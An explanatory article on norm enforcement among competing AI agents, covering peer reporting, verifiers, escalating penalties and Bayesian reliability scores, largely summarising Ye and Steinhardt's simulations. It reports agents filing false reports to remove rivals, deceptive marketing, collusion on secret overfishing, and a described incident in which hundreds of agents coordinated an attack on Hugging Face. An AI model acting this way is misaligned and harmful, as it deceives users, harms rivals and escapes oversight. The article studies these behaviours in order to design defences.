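# Reliability Scores and Escalating Penalties for Enforcing Norms Among AI Agents

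## Norms, violations and enforcement among autonomous agents

Norm enforcement among AI agents means getting software agents with different owners to follow common rules in a shared environment, and dealing with the agents that don't. An agent here is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal its owner has set. The owners' goals often conflict, as when sellers want the same customers or fishing fleets want the same fish, and breaking a rule can be the quickest way to get ahead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

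Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated an advertising platform and gave each agent a product to promote. Every round, each agent posts an advertisement, and 64 simulated users each vote for their favorite post or abstain. An agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, ban deceptive claims. Any agent can report another for breaking them, and the platform may then ban the accused. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report Agent 6 because a post about a JBL speaker "might be taking away potential customers from my product", which is a complaint about competition rather than deception. If the speaker post was honest, a platform that accepted the report without checking it would ban an agent that had followed the rules, and the remaining agents, including the accuser, could gain its votes.

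A norm is a stated rule on acceptable behaviour that agents can break, and a violation is an act that breaks one. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) represent a norm by the condition under which it applies, what it requires or forbids, a deadline, and the sanction for breaking it. The rule on deceptive claims, for example, applies whenever an agent posts, forbids deception, never lapses, and carries a possible ban.

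A report is one agent's accusation that another has broken a norm, and it is false if the accused did not break the norm. The verifier is the model or person that checks whether the violation took place. A sanction is a penalty the platform imposes on an agent for an offence, such as a warning, a fine, a suspension or removal. A reliability score is a running estimate of how far to trust an agent, based on its record. Designers can compute the score from different parts of that record, and which part they choose matters a good deal.

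### The steps of enforcement

Any enforcement mechanism has to get through five steps. The report against Agent 6 can serve to illustrate them.

1. Evidence. Something brings a possible violation to the platform's notice. Here it is a report, which consists of a target and a reason in free text. A platform could also inspect agents at random or scan every post.
2. Weighing. The platform works out how much the evidence is worth. It can have a verifier read Agent 6's recent posts against the norms, and it can count the report for more or less depending on who filed it.
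3. Decision. The platform compares the result with a threshold. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier returns 0 for no violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case and 1 for a clear violation, and only a 1 counts against the accused.
4. Sanction. In these simulations the only sanction is removal, after which the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.
5. Updated record. The platform stores what it found about the accused, the accuser or both. If the verifier clears the speaker post, the accuser now has a false report on its record, and a reliability score that rates its reports goes down.

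The fifth step matters because the second step uses its results. A platform that keeps no record has to treat every report as if it came from an unknown agent, so an agent whose accusation fails can file another in the next round with no loss of credibility.

Researchers on multi-agent systems divided enforcement into similar parts well before language-model agents. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) describe a process with a detector that notices actions the norms cover, an evaluator that judges them and picks a sanction, and an executor that applies it. The evaluator consults a store of past sanctions and their outcomes, which serves as the record. A controller then checks whether agents behave better after a sanction. Ye and Steinhardt's platform has no controller and would have little use for one, since removed agents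 leave no later behaviour to check. A platform that relied on fines or suspensions would need one.

Ye and Steinhardt also always use voluntary reports as evidence and removal as the sanction, varying only how the platform validates and weighs the reports. Their experiments therefore provide good evidence about weighing reports, but little about whether another source of evidence or a milder sanction would work better.

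### Two kinds of offence

The agent that reported Agent 6 may not have broken any norm. The advertising platform's nine norms are all about advertisements, and none forbids a false report. An agent could post honest advertisements for the whole simulation, try every round to get a rival banned, and still comply with a strict reading of the rules.

An agent can break a norm, as when a seller invents a product's benefits, or abuse the enforcement mechanism, as when a seller uses the platform's power to ban to get rid of a competitor. These are separate offences, and an agent can commit either without the other. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated fishery, for instance, agents that tended to break the fishing rules still filed mostly accurate reports, presumably because a rival's overfishing left fewer fish for them.

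European law already penalizes illegal posts and unfounded complaints differently. Under the Digital Services Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*), an online platform must suspend its service to users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. If people frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must stop processing their complaints, but they can still use the rest of the platform. Both suspensions last for a reasonable period and require a prior warning.

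A reliability score can track offences in an agent's advertisements or in its reports. The best-tested design, Ye and Steinhardt's EscRepVote, rates only the reports. A false report makes the agent's later reports count for less but never gets the agent removed. An agent is removed only when other agents report it and the verifier agrees.

A high score in EscRepVote means that an agent has accused others accurately, but it is not evidence that the agent's own posts are honest. A deceptive advertiser that accurately reports other agents' deceptions keeps its full influence until somebody reports it. Ye and Steinhardt mention, as future work, a score that also draws on an agent's posts and messages. Such a score would help catch more misconduct, but it might also let an agent raise its score with hundreds of harmless posts and then use the added influence to make false accusations. That risk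 is a reason to want separate scores even on a platform that tracks both deceptive posts and false accusations.

### When an offence does not pay

The economics of punishment starts from the assumption that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else (Becker, 1974, *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968). On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

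Let g be the gain from an offence over behaving properly, p the probability that the platform detects and punishes it, and F the size of the sanction, in the same units as g. The offence does not pay if

g < p × F.

If a deceptive advertisement brings in 10 extra votes and the platform catches one in five such advertisements, then g = 10 and p = 0.2, so F must exceed 50. If the platform catches only one in twenty, F must exceed 200.

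This differs slightly from the rule economists usually recommend. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, set the best fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. That fine is meant to make offenders pay for the damage they do, so anyone who gains more than the damage will still offend. If the deceptive advertisement did harm worth only 4 votes, the fine would be 20 and the expected fine 4, and the agent would still post it. A platform that wants no deceptive advertisements has to base the fine on the agent's gain.

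False accusations make rule-breaking harder to deter. Suppose an agent that keeps the rules still faces a probability q of the same sanction, because rivals report it and the verifier errs. Complying then carries an expected sanction of q × F, so the condition for deterrence becomes g < (p − q) × F. With q at 0.1, the sanction in the example has to exceed 100 instead of 50. If q rises to 0.2, innocent and guilty agents face the same risk, and no sanction, however large, deters anyone. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about wrongful convictions and about police who frame innocent people, and it applies at least as well to a platform where any competitor can make the accusation.

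The condition also covers false reporting itself. A platform that does nothing to an agent whose accusation fails has set F at zero, so a false report pays as long as it brings any gain at all. Some rough arithmetic shows what changes if the platform bans the false reporters it catches. Take 16 agents that split 64 votes evenly, four each. Getting one rival banned raises everyone else's share to about 4.3 votes. The accuser is risking its whole income for an improvement of 7%, and a detection probability above one in sixteen makes that a bad bet. But an agent that could clear out half the field with a single batch of reports would double its votes, and the platform would have to catch it more than half the time. (Votes won't really split evenly. Banning a seller of the same kind of product should be worth more.)

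All of this assumes that the agent knows p and F. Polinsky and Shavell note that behaviour depends on the probability and sanction people perceive, which can differ from the true ones. In their instructions, Ye and Steinhardt warned their marketing agents that violations "may result in account suspension" but gave no odds. Each round the agents saw a list of those the platform had banned, but got no direct information on who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had upheld.

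The agent's choices must also respond to later reward. Removal takes away only an agent's future votes, so in a simulation of 15 rounds an agent loses nothing by committing a violation in the last round. It is also unclear whether language models weigh future losses against present gains as the theory requires. Ye and Steinhardt, citing earlier work on language models in games, hold that classical assumptions of rationality fail for these models.

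Someone must also be able to make the agent bear the penalty F. The law has long faced this problem with employees who can't pay a fine. If the fine falls on the employee alone, the employee and employer together escape part of it, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the employer should bear at least the unpaid part. A software agent has only the money its owner gives it, and a ban may not deter an owner who can cheaply start a new agent under a new name.

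### Deterrence and containment

When those assumptions fail, a platform can still prevent violations through containment, which means limiting or removing the agent. Deterrence works only if the agent expects no net gain from a violation, but containment works whatever the agent expects. Polinsky and Shavell call containment "incapacitation", and their examples include taking away a driver's licence and barring a business from a market.

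Deterrence and containment call for different sanctions. A deterrent has to grow as detection gets rarer, which is why F went from 50 to 200 above. A ban that serves only to contain an agent should last as long as the harm the agent would otherwise do exceeds the loss from keeping it out, regardless of p. Containment can also make sense for an agent that no threat would influence, which may be true of a badly trained language model.

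Work on multi-agent systems distinguishes sanctioning, which responds to a violation after it happens, from regimentation, which in Dell'Anna and colleagues' account makes the violation impossible but reduces the agents' autonomy. The advertising platform uses regimentation in one small way, by discarding an agent's second report of the same target in a round. To block deceptive claims in the same way, the software would have to recognise them before they were posted, and most norms worth having probably need that kind of judgement.

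Removal contains violating agents, and the prospect of it may also deter violations. But Ye and Steinhardt's main measure compares the share of violating agents that a mechanism removes with the share of compliant agents it removes, which measures only containment. A mechanism could score well without deterring any violations. Ye and Steinhardt describe the reliability score's effect as partly deterrent, but the agents' instructions don't mention any consequence for false reporters, and agents aren't shown their own scores. It seems more likely that the score also works by containment, taking influence away from agents that have misused it.

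### Where the designs come from

Researchers studied norms among software agents before language models existed, usually with formal logic and agents whose beliefs and goals were explicitly programmed. Yan and colleagues find that most of these designs regiment norms and few deal explicitly with sanctions. They describe one exception, by Fagundes and colleagues, in which agents weigh the penalty for a violation and the probability of detection before deciding whether to comply, as in Becker's calculation.

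The reliability score has a different origin, in online reputation systems. Sites such as eBay let strangers who have traded rate each other, so that others can use the record of past dealings to decide whom to trust. The operators of these sites also learned early that users can file malicious ratings.

Human communities have long punished first offences lightly and repeat offences more heavily. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described this practice, which she called graduated sanctions, in fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Ye and Steinhardt, who cite other work on peer punishment but not hers, escalate the penalty for false reports instead. In EscRepVote, a reporter needs more accurate reports to make up for each further false one, while an agent that the platform convicts of breaking a norm is removed after its first conviction.

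## How violations are detected and how reporting is abused

A platform can find violations by checking everything its agents do, by checking a random sample, or by letting the agents report each other. More checking catches more violations but takes more resources. Reporting can be abused, because an agent may report a rival only to get it removed.

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) reviews several designs for central checking. In one, by Esteva and colleagues, each agent has a "governor", a program that filters all the agent's messages to other agents for compliance with the norms. Such a system misses few violations, but the platform has to run every check, including those on agents that did nothing wrong. Checking 64 agents once in each of 15 rounds takes 960 checks.

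A platform that audits a random tenth of posts spends about a tenth as much on checking as one that audits them all, but it misses about nine-tenths of violations. Deterrence requires g < p × F, where g is the gain from a violation, p is the probability of detection and F is the sanction, so this platform needs a sanction more than ten times the gain. Random audits have a clear advantage over reports because competitors can't choose who is checked.

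Peer reports use what agents already see. A chatbot that loses a contest, for example, has already read the winner's answer, so it can flag a violation with almost no extra work. But reporting is voluntary. In pilot runs of their chatbot simulation, Ye and Steinhardt found that agents seldom reported even obvious violations, so they added a reminder to every agent's instructions.

Peer reports also may not save money. A platform that verifies reports makes one check per report, while checking every post centrally takes one check per agent per round. If agents average more than one report per round, central checking would be cheaper. Ye and Steinhardt argue that large verifiers would cost too much at scale, which is plausible, but none of their mechanisms runs their small, cheap verifier over every post.

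### Paying agents to monitor

Checking other agents' posts takes work, and an agent with nothing to gain will leave it to somebody else. Alechina and colleagues pay for the work in tokens, a virtual currency whose only use is that posting costs one token. Their example is a website where another agent can check each submission before it appears. It works like this:

1. The platform picks an agent at random to submit something. A successful posting is worth 1 unit of utility to that agent. It pays one token, which goes to another agent chosen at random.
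2. The submitting agent asks for volunteers to monitor. The platform draws one of them at random, and checking costs that monitor a small amount of utility, α.
3. If the submission complies with the norm, it appears on the site and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the submission breaks the norm, the platform discards it and the monitor earns 1/b tokens, where b is the share of submissions that are bad. A randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays.

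If one submission in five is bad, a monitor earns five tokens for each bad one it finds. A check therefore earns one token on average, which is the price of a posting.

Charging a random agent for somebody else's violation is meant to keep the number of tokens constant. If there were too many in circulation, agents wouldn't need to monitor, and if there were too few, they wouldn't have enough to post. The violations in this version are accidents that happen to every agent equally often, so each agent loses as many tokens on average as it would if offenders were charged.

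Each agent has to decide when to volunteer. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents, and they care enough about the future, there is a threshold k such that volunteering whenever you have fewer than k tokens is very nearly the best strategy, provided the others do the same. In this equilibrium somebody is always willing to monitor, so every bad submission meets a monitor and enforcement is perfect. In simulations the distribution of tokens stayed stable with as few as 1,000 agents. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody monitors and everything goes up. The platform can avoid it by publishing the better strategy and asking agents to follow it.)

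This depends on violations being accidental. Strict monitoring doesn't make accidental violations less frequent, so monitors always have some to detect.

Now suppose agents choose whether to break the norm, and a bad submission is worth κ, which is greater than 1. Then there is no equilibrium with perfect enforcement. If monitors caught every bad submission, no agent would make one. Monitors earn tokens only for finding violations, so they would stop checking, and agents would again gain from bad submissions. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), which gives an earlier version of the proof, adds that an agent that did volunteer to monitor would just claim to have found nothing.

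The solution combines paid monitoring with random audits. After the agent submits, the platform calls for a monitor with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad submission gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth κ if it does, so its expected value is 1, the same as a good one. In the notation of the previous section, the gain g is κ − 1, the loss on detection F is κ, and 1 − 1/κ is the value of p at which g = p × F. If a bad submission is worth twice as much as a good one, the platform has to check half of all submissions.

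At that point agents are indifferent between good and bad submissions, and the designer can choose a small tolerable rate of bad ones, β*. The platform pays monitors 1/β* tokens for each violation they find. It checks less often when the rate of bad submissions falls below β* and more often when it rises above, which pushes the rate back toward β*. With β* at 5% and κ at 2, a monitor earns 20 tokens per violation found, and half the bad submissions go unchecked, so 2.5% of all submissions are violations that reach the site. The designer can make β* as small as they like but not zero, because monitors earn tokens only by finding violations.

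False reports cause little trouble in this scheme, mainly for two reasons. First, a monitor that finds a violation can show evidence that others can check almost instantly, so an agent gains nothing by making a false accusation. Assuming such quick checks is reasonable for a copyrighted image, but much less so for a claim that an advertisement is misleading. Alechina and colleagues recognise this problem and address disputed norms in separate work. Second, the agents don't compete. One agent's posting takes nothing away from another's, so no agent gains by having another's posting discarded.

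### Three competitive environments

Ye and Steinhardt drop both features. Their agents compete, and a language model has to judge whether a violation took place. They built three environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds, in which agents can send private messages and report each other. Each agent's context holds its last five rounds.

The social media environment is the advertising platform described earlier, with 16, 32 or 64 agents. Agents see the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts from the previous round.

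In the chatbot environment, the same numbers of agents act as competing chatbot services. Each round, the platform pairs them at random and gives both agents in a pair the same user request. Five simulated users vote on the answers. The winner earns 1, and neither agent earns anything in a tie. Agents also see a leaderboard. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use, and cover harmful content, privacy, impersonation and accuracy.

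In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. After an opening round for discussion, each agent catches up to 100 fish a round, and its catch is its reward. If P fish remain, the stock grows by 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000) before the next round. Growth peaks at 225 fish, when 1,500 remain, so 20 agents could each take about 11 fish a round indefinitely. If all 20 took 100, they would empty the lake in the second round of fishing. Once the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and no agent earns anything more. The norms, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from a United Nations code of conduct, call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches. Every agent sees what the others caught.

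### How the researchers made bad agents

Half the agents in each simulation are good and half are bad. Most of the experiments use versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in two ways.

The first was finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The training set was 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. Betley and colleagues had already found that narrow training of this kind makes models misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The good agents in these runs were finetuned the same way on good advice and secure code. All the agents had instructions to follow the norms.

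The other bad agents got a prompt, in one of three versions:

- The aggressiveness-only prompt tells the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints, without mentioning reports.
- The subtle abuse prompt adds that norm enforcement may be a way to eliminate competitors.
- The explicit abuse prompt adds an instruction to use the report action and invent plausible justifications.

The good agents in these runs got a friendly prompt that asks them to look for violations and report them.

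Two other models assess the agents' conduct. The judge, gpt-5-mini, labels violations for the experiment, and its labels determine which reports count as false. It reads each agent's last three rounds, including its private reasoning. The platform can use the runtime verifier, Qwen3-0.6B, during the simulation. This model receives only the agents' actions, as it would on a real platform, and has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the agents it assesses.

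Ye and Steinhardt compared the judge with a more expensive model, gpt-5.4, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. The judge rarely flagged an agent that gpt-5.4 had cleared, but it missed between a fifth and a quarter of those that gpt-5.4 flagged. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate. These misses affect reports by both good and bad agents, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference between the two groups.

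### When every report leads to removal

The simplest mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, removes any agent that another agent reports. They ran it eight times in each setting with different random seeds.

The finetuned bad agents broke the norms much more often than the good agents in all three environments. On social media and in the chatbot contest, the bad agents also filed mostly false reports, and the Naive mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and Naive worked more or less as intended, removing bad agents faster and keeping more of the good ones.

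Some of the bad agents stated their motives openly. One wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition" as it reported an agent selling a similar product. Ye and Steinhardt reviewed 896 social media transcripts and found this kind of reasoning far more often among bad agents than good ones. Agents don't have to write down their motives, so such motives are probably more common than the transcripts show.

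When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the bad agents again filed mostly false reports on social media and in the chatbot contest, and mostly accurate ones in the fishery. On social media, models finetuned on 1,000 examples filed no reports. As the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 20,000, both the bad agents' false reports and the good agents' accurate reports increased.

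Prompted agents showed nearly the opposite pattern. On social media and in the chatbot contest, the aggressiveness-only prompt raised false reporting only modestly, and agents came close to the finetuned agents' level only when given a hint about abusing reports. In the fishery, even the aggressiveness-only agents filed false reports far more often than the finetuned agents, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

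### Is the abuse strategic?

Ye and Steinhardt think the finetuned agents are responding to incentives. On social media and in the chatbot contest, any competitor can attract users, whether or not it follows the norms, so an agent benefits from getting rid of any competitor. In the fishery, overfishing leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the worst offenders. Ye and Steinhardt think the prompted agents attack everybody because their instructions push them to.

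The accurate reports in the fishery don't seem to be due to violators being more common there than in the chatbot contest. If they were more common, even random accusations would be right more often. But in the samples that Ye and Steinhardt used to test the judge, it flagged 55% of fishery agents and 56% of chatbot agents.

Overfishing may also be easier to see, because fishery agents get a list of everyone's catches, while a chatbot agent sees only its last opponent's answer. This probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because aggressive prompted agents saw the same catches and still filed false reports. On social media, showing agents 16 top posts instead of 4 did not meaningfully change false reporting.

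The incentive argument is weaker for the chatbot contest than for social media. A social media agent gains votes when any rival disappears. A chatbot agent plays one match per round against a random opponent, so removing a rival raises its expected reward only if that rival was harder to beat than average, and removing a weak one lowers it. An agent can also improve its place on the leaderboard by removing those above it, and the reminder that Ye and Steinhardt added to the chatbot instructions mentions improving that place in the same sentence as reporting. The good agents read the same reminder and filed few false reports, so the reminder doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, though it may have made the bad agents' abuse more frequent.

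Ye and Steinhardt found no clear change in the rate of false reports as they varied the number of agents, even though a ban helps each survivor less when there are more competitors. One ban raises each survivor's votes by about 7% in the earlier example of 16 social media agents, but by only 1.6% if there are 64. The researchers suggest that abuse may benefit agents whenever it is possible, or that current models aren't sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition. The result doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations, because a false report carries no penalty under Naive, so a perfectly calculating agent would file one even for a gain of 1.6%.

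The finetuned agents use the Instruct version of the Qwen model and the prompted agents use the Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering. So some of the difference between the two groups could come from the models rather than from how the researchers made the agents bad.

The finetuned agents' reports fit the incentives reasonably well, but it's unclear whether the agents calculate what a report will gain them or have become generally hostile to competitors. The answer affects which remedies will work. Large enough penalties should stop a calculating agent from filing false reports, but a hostile one will continue until the platform ignores its reports or removes it.

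### Two repairs, Checked and Backfire

The obvious fix is to verify reports before acting on them. In the Checked mechanism, an agent files a report with a reason. The runtime verifier reads the reason, the norms, and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions. The platform removes the accused only if the verifier returns a 1, its score for a clear violation.

Verification filters out many fabricated reports, but an agent whose report fails faces no penalty and can try again next round. Suppose the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of false reports. An agent that falsely reports the same honest rival in 14 rounds then has about a 51% chance of getting it banned, if the verdicts are independent. They probably aren't, because the verifier will tend to reach the same verdict on similar posts, so the real chance is likely to be lower. The platform also pays for all 14 checks. A better verifier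 would reduce the gain from lying, but it wouldn't penalize failed reports.

The accuser also writes the reason that the verifier reads, and could use it to mislead a verifier that is a small model. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they didn't model attacks on the verifier.

Backfire penalizes false reports. The platform verifies each report as in Checked and removes the accused if the verifier returns 1. If the verifier rejects the report, the platform removes the reporter instead. Since only a score of 1 counts as valid, the platform presumably also removes the reporter when the verifier returns an uncertain 0.5.

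Under this rule, an agent that files mostly false reports will soon be removed, but an honest agent that reports often may be removed too. Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports because either the agent or the verifier misread a post. After seven reports, the agent has a 52% chance of having been removed, and that chance rises with each further report. The platform treats an agent that makes a mistake in one report out of ten the same way as an agent that lies in nine out of ten, because it looks at each report separately and keeps no record of the others.

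Backfire also discourages accurate reports. When 16 agents share the votes evenly, an agent that makes an honest report should expect to lose votes if the chance of rejection is above one in sixteen, the same threshold as for a false report. An agent that cares only about its own votes would report only the clearest violations.

A platform needs a penalty that is mild for one failed report and serious for many. Ye and Steinhardt build such a penalty into RepVote, which gives an agent's future reports less weight when the verifier rejects its current one.

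### Who has a reason to report?

All these mechanisms need a witness with a reason to report what it saw. Competition can provide that reason, since an agent that gains from a rival's removal benefits from finding real violations as well as from inventing them. In the fishery, competition gave even bad agents a reason to report.

Agents that break the rules together have a motive not to report each other. Ye and Steinhardt found early signs of this in the fishery, where some bad agents sent private messages proposing secret overfishing. Others used the threat of reporting a competitor as leverage, which can lead agents to agree not to report each other.

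Alechina and colleagues deal with collusion by choosing monitors at random. If m of the n agents form a coalition, the chance that a member's submission goes to another member is (m − 1)/n. For a coalition of 50 among 1,000 agents, that is 4.9%. If three monitors must all approve a submission, the chance that all three belong to the coalition falls to about one in 9,000. They expect three monitors to be enough in practice.

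A real case suggests that coalitions can be much larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for the research nonprofit METR, examines how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one agent's reasoning included the line "We should obey collective".

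If a platform had picked a monitor at random from those 1,200 agents to check one of the attackers, it would have picked another attacker 58% of the time. With three monitors, all three would have been attackers about 20% of the time, and the platform would have needed six to bring that chance below 5%. Relying on six monitors also assumes that the other 500 agents would have reported what they saw.

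The incident is only indirect evidence about enforcement on a shared platform. The agents all came from one company and were taking the same kind of test, so they had little reason to compete. Agents with different owners should have more reason to report each other, at least until they find that cooperating benefits them more.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest two ways to get more reports but tested neither. A platform could give small bonuses for accurate reports, or it could require each agent to review another randomly chosen agent every few rounds. Bonuses might help with indifferent agents, but members of a coalition could still stay silent if they gain more from silence than from the bonus. Compulsory reviews ensure that agents check each other, though a colluding reviewer can still claim to have seen nothing. To catch that, the platform would have to audit some of the reviewed agents itself,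 using a verifier that doesn't belong to any of the competitors.

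## Estimating an agent's reliability from its record

RepVote, unlike Checked and Backfire, keeps a record of each agent's reports. It counts how many the verifier has upheld and how many it has rejected, and uses these counts to compute a reliability score that sets the weight of the agent's next report.

### From counts to a score

Suppose an agent has a fixed probability x that its next report is valid, and the platform must estimate x from the agent's record of v valid reports and f false ones. The obvious estimate, v / (v + f), is undefined for a new agent and not much use for a nearly new one, since a single rejected report gives a score of 0 and a single upheld report gives 1.

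The usual remedy is to start with a guess about x, called a prior, and let the record correct it. RepVote's prior is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1).

An agent with a given x produces a record of v valid and f false reports with probability proportional to x^v × (1 − x)^f. Bayes' rule combines the guess and the record by multiplying them, which gives

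x^(a+v−1) × (1 − x)^(b+f−1).

That is another beta distribution, with parameters a + v and b + f. Its mean is the score:

score = (a + v) / (a + b + v + f).

The prior therefore has the same effect as starting every agent's record with a valid reports and b false ones. Ye and Steinhardt set a = 2 and b = 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3. One false report lowers it to 2/4, or 1/2, and two valid reports then bring it back to 2/3.

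The sum a + b determines how quickly the record outweighs the guess. With a = 20 and b = 10, a newcomer would also start at 2/3, but its first false report would lower its score only to 0.65. Ye and Steinhardt wanted a first false report to lower the score noticeably while leaving room for recovery, so they chose the prior to produce that effect rather than fitting it to data.

### How much evidence is behind a score?

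A newcomer has a score of 2/3, and so does an experienced agent with 40 valid reports and 20 false ones, since 42/63 is also 2/3. The newcomer's score is much less certain because there is almost no evidence behind it. The standard deviation of the beta distribution is 0.24 for the newcomer and 0.06 for the experienced agent. One more false report would lower the newcomer's score to 0.50 but the experienced agent's only to 0.66.

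RepVote uses only the mean, so these two agents have the same influence. Earlier designs also tracked uncertainty. The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002 for electronic markets, attaches a certainty to each trust value, according to *Survey of trust models in different network domains* (2010). Subjective logic, a related formalism, makes uncertainty an explicit component of the rating, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

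How much uncertainty in the score matters depends on how the platform uses the score. If it removed agents based on reports alone, it would first need a lot of evidence about the reporter. RepVote uses the score only to decide which accusations to verify. For that purpose, uncertainty is, if anything, a reason to run the check, because checking a newcomer's report provides more information than checking a veteran's. Ignoring the uncertainty probably does little harm in this design.

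### RepVote step by step

1. The platform gives every agent a starting score of 2/3 for its reports. It also keeps a suspicion total for every agent as a possible target, starting at 0.
2. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total.
3. If the total is still below 2/3, nothing more happens. Once it reaches 2/3, the runtime verifier reads the target's recent actions.
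4. If the verifier finds a clear violation, the platform removes the target and credits a valid report to every agent that contributed to the total. If not, the target stays and each contributor gets a false report on its record.
5. The suspicion total goes back to 0.

The threshold equals a newcomer's score, so one report from a newcomer is enough to start a check. Ye and Steinhardt chose this to keep the mechanism responsive in the early rounds. An agent with one false report and no valid ones has a score of 1/2, so its next report alone does not start a check. Two such agents reporting the same target have a combined score of 1, which is enough to start one. Even three agents with five false reports each can add up to 0.75. Discredited agents can therefore still take up the verifier's time by acting as a group, but they can't get anyone removed unless the verifier agrees.

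The verifier is told to check whether the target broke any of the norms, not whether the reporter's stated reason is true. An agent that makes up an accusation of deceptive claims against a rival still gets credit if the rival broke another rule, such as the one on broken landing pages. The score therefore measures how often an agent accuses guilty targets, which isn't quite the same as honesty. If half the agents on a platform are violators and the verifier is perfect, an agent that accuses others at random will end up with a score near 1/2.

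### Do one agent's repeated reports add up?

An agent can report the same target only once per round, but Ye and Steinhardt call the suspicion total "cumulative", and they describe no rule that stops the agent from adding to it again in the next round. Their mathematical analysis seems to assume this can't happen, since it says an agent whose score has fallen below the threshold can't trigger verification on its own. That holds for a single report, but the agent could trigger verification with several reports if they add up across rounds.

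Under Checked, an agent that falsely reported one honest rival in 14 rounds had a 51% chance of getting it removed, given a verifier that upholds 5% of false reports. Under RepVote, the chance is 26% if the agent's reports add up, nobody else reports the rival, each failed check puts one false report on the agent's record, and the verdicts are independent. In that case, six of the reports start a check: the 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th, 10th and 13th. If the reports don't add up, the rival faces one check and a 5% chance of removal.

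If repeated reports from one agent don't add up, an honest agent can get stuck with a low score. An agent's record changes only when the verifier checks one of its reports. If its first report fails, its score is 1/2, and from then on its reports lead to a check only when another agent accuses the same target. Reports were sparse in these simulations, so the agent might wait a long time for a chance to raise its score. A platform could avoid this by verifying a small random share of the reports from low-scoring agents, though this would require extra checks.

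### Other ways to compute a score

The simplest reputation systems add up ratings. eBay's feedback forum did this, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that its ratings were overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. Totals also favour sellers with many ratings. A seller with 100 positive and 20 negative ratings has a net total of 80, which is higher than that of a seller with 70 positive and no negative ratings.

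The beta reputation system uses a proportion instead. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) applies it to the general conduct of nodes in a network. With r good and s bad acts,

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the RepVote formula with a = b = 1, so newcomers start at 1/2. The beta reputation system also has a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new observation, the platform multiplies the old counts by λ:

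r_new = λ × r_old + 1 after a good act, or λ × r_old after a bad one,

and likewise for s. If λ is 0.9, an act counts for 0.9 after one further observation and about 0.35 after ten. The two counts together can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 in this case, so the platform never becomes very certain about anybody.

Recent frameworks for language-model agents often use an exponential moving average. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, assign tasks to GPT-4 agents and update each agent's score after every task by

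score_new = λ × score_old + (1 − λ) × result,

where the result, between 0 and 1, combines quality and speed. This rates general conduct. Unlike the beta score, it keeps no count of how much evidence it has seen. With λ at 0.9, a new result always makes up a tenth of the score, whether it is the agent's second task or its thousandth.

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) starts from the same average but subtracts two penalties from each new result. One grows with the agent's failure rate over its whole history, and the other with its anomalies over its last few tasks. An old failure therefore continues to affect the estimate, although later successes reduce its effect.

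### Whose ratings count?

All the formulas so far take the ratings as given. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, weights each rating by the standing of the agent that gives it. Each peer i compares its good and bad downloads from every other peer j, setting negative balances to zero, and divides by its total. The result, c_ij, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. Each peer's standing t is then the trust it receives, weighted by the standing of those who give it:

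t_j = sum over all i of c_ij × t_i.

The definition is circular, but one can solve it by starting with equal standings and applying the formula over and over. (In matrix terms, the solution is the principal eigenvector of the trust matrix.)

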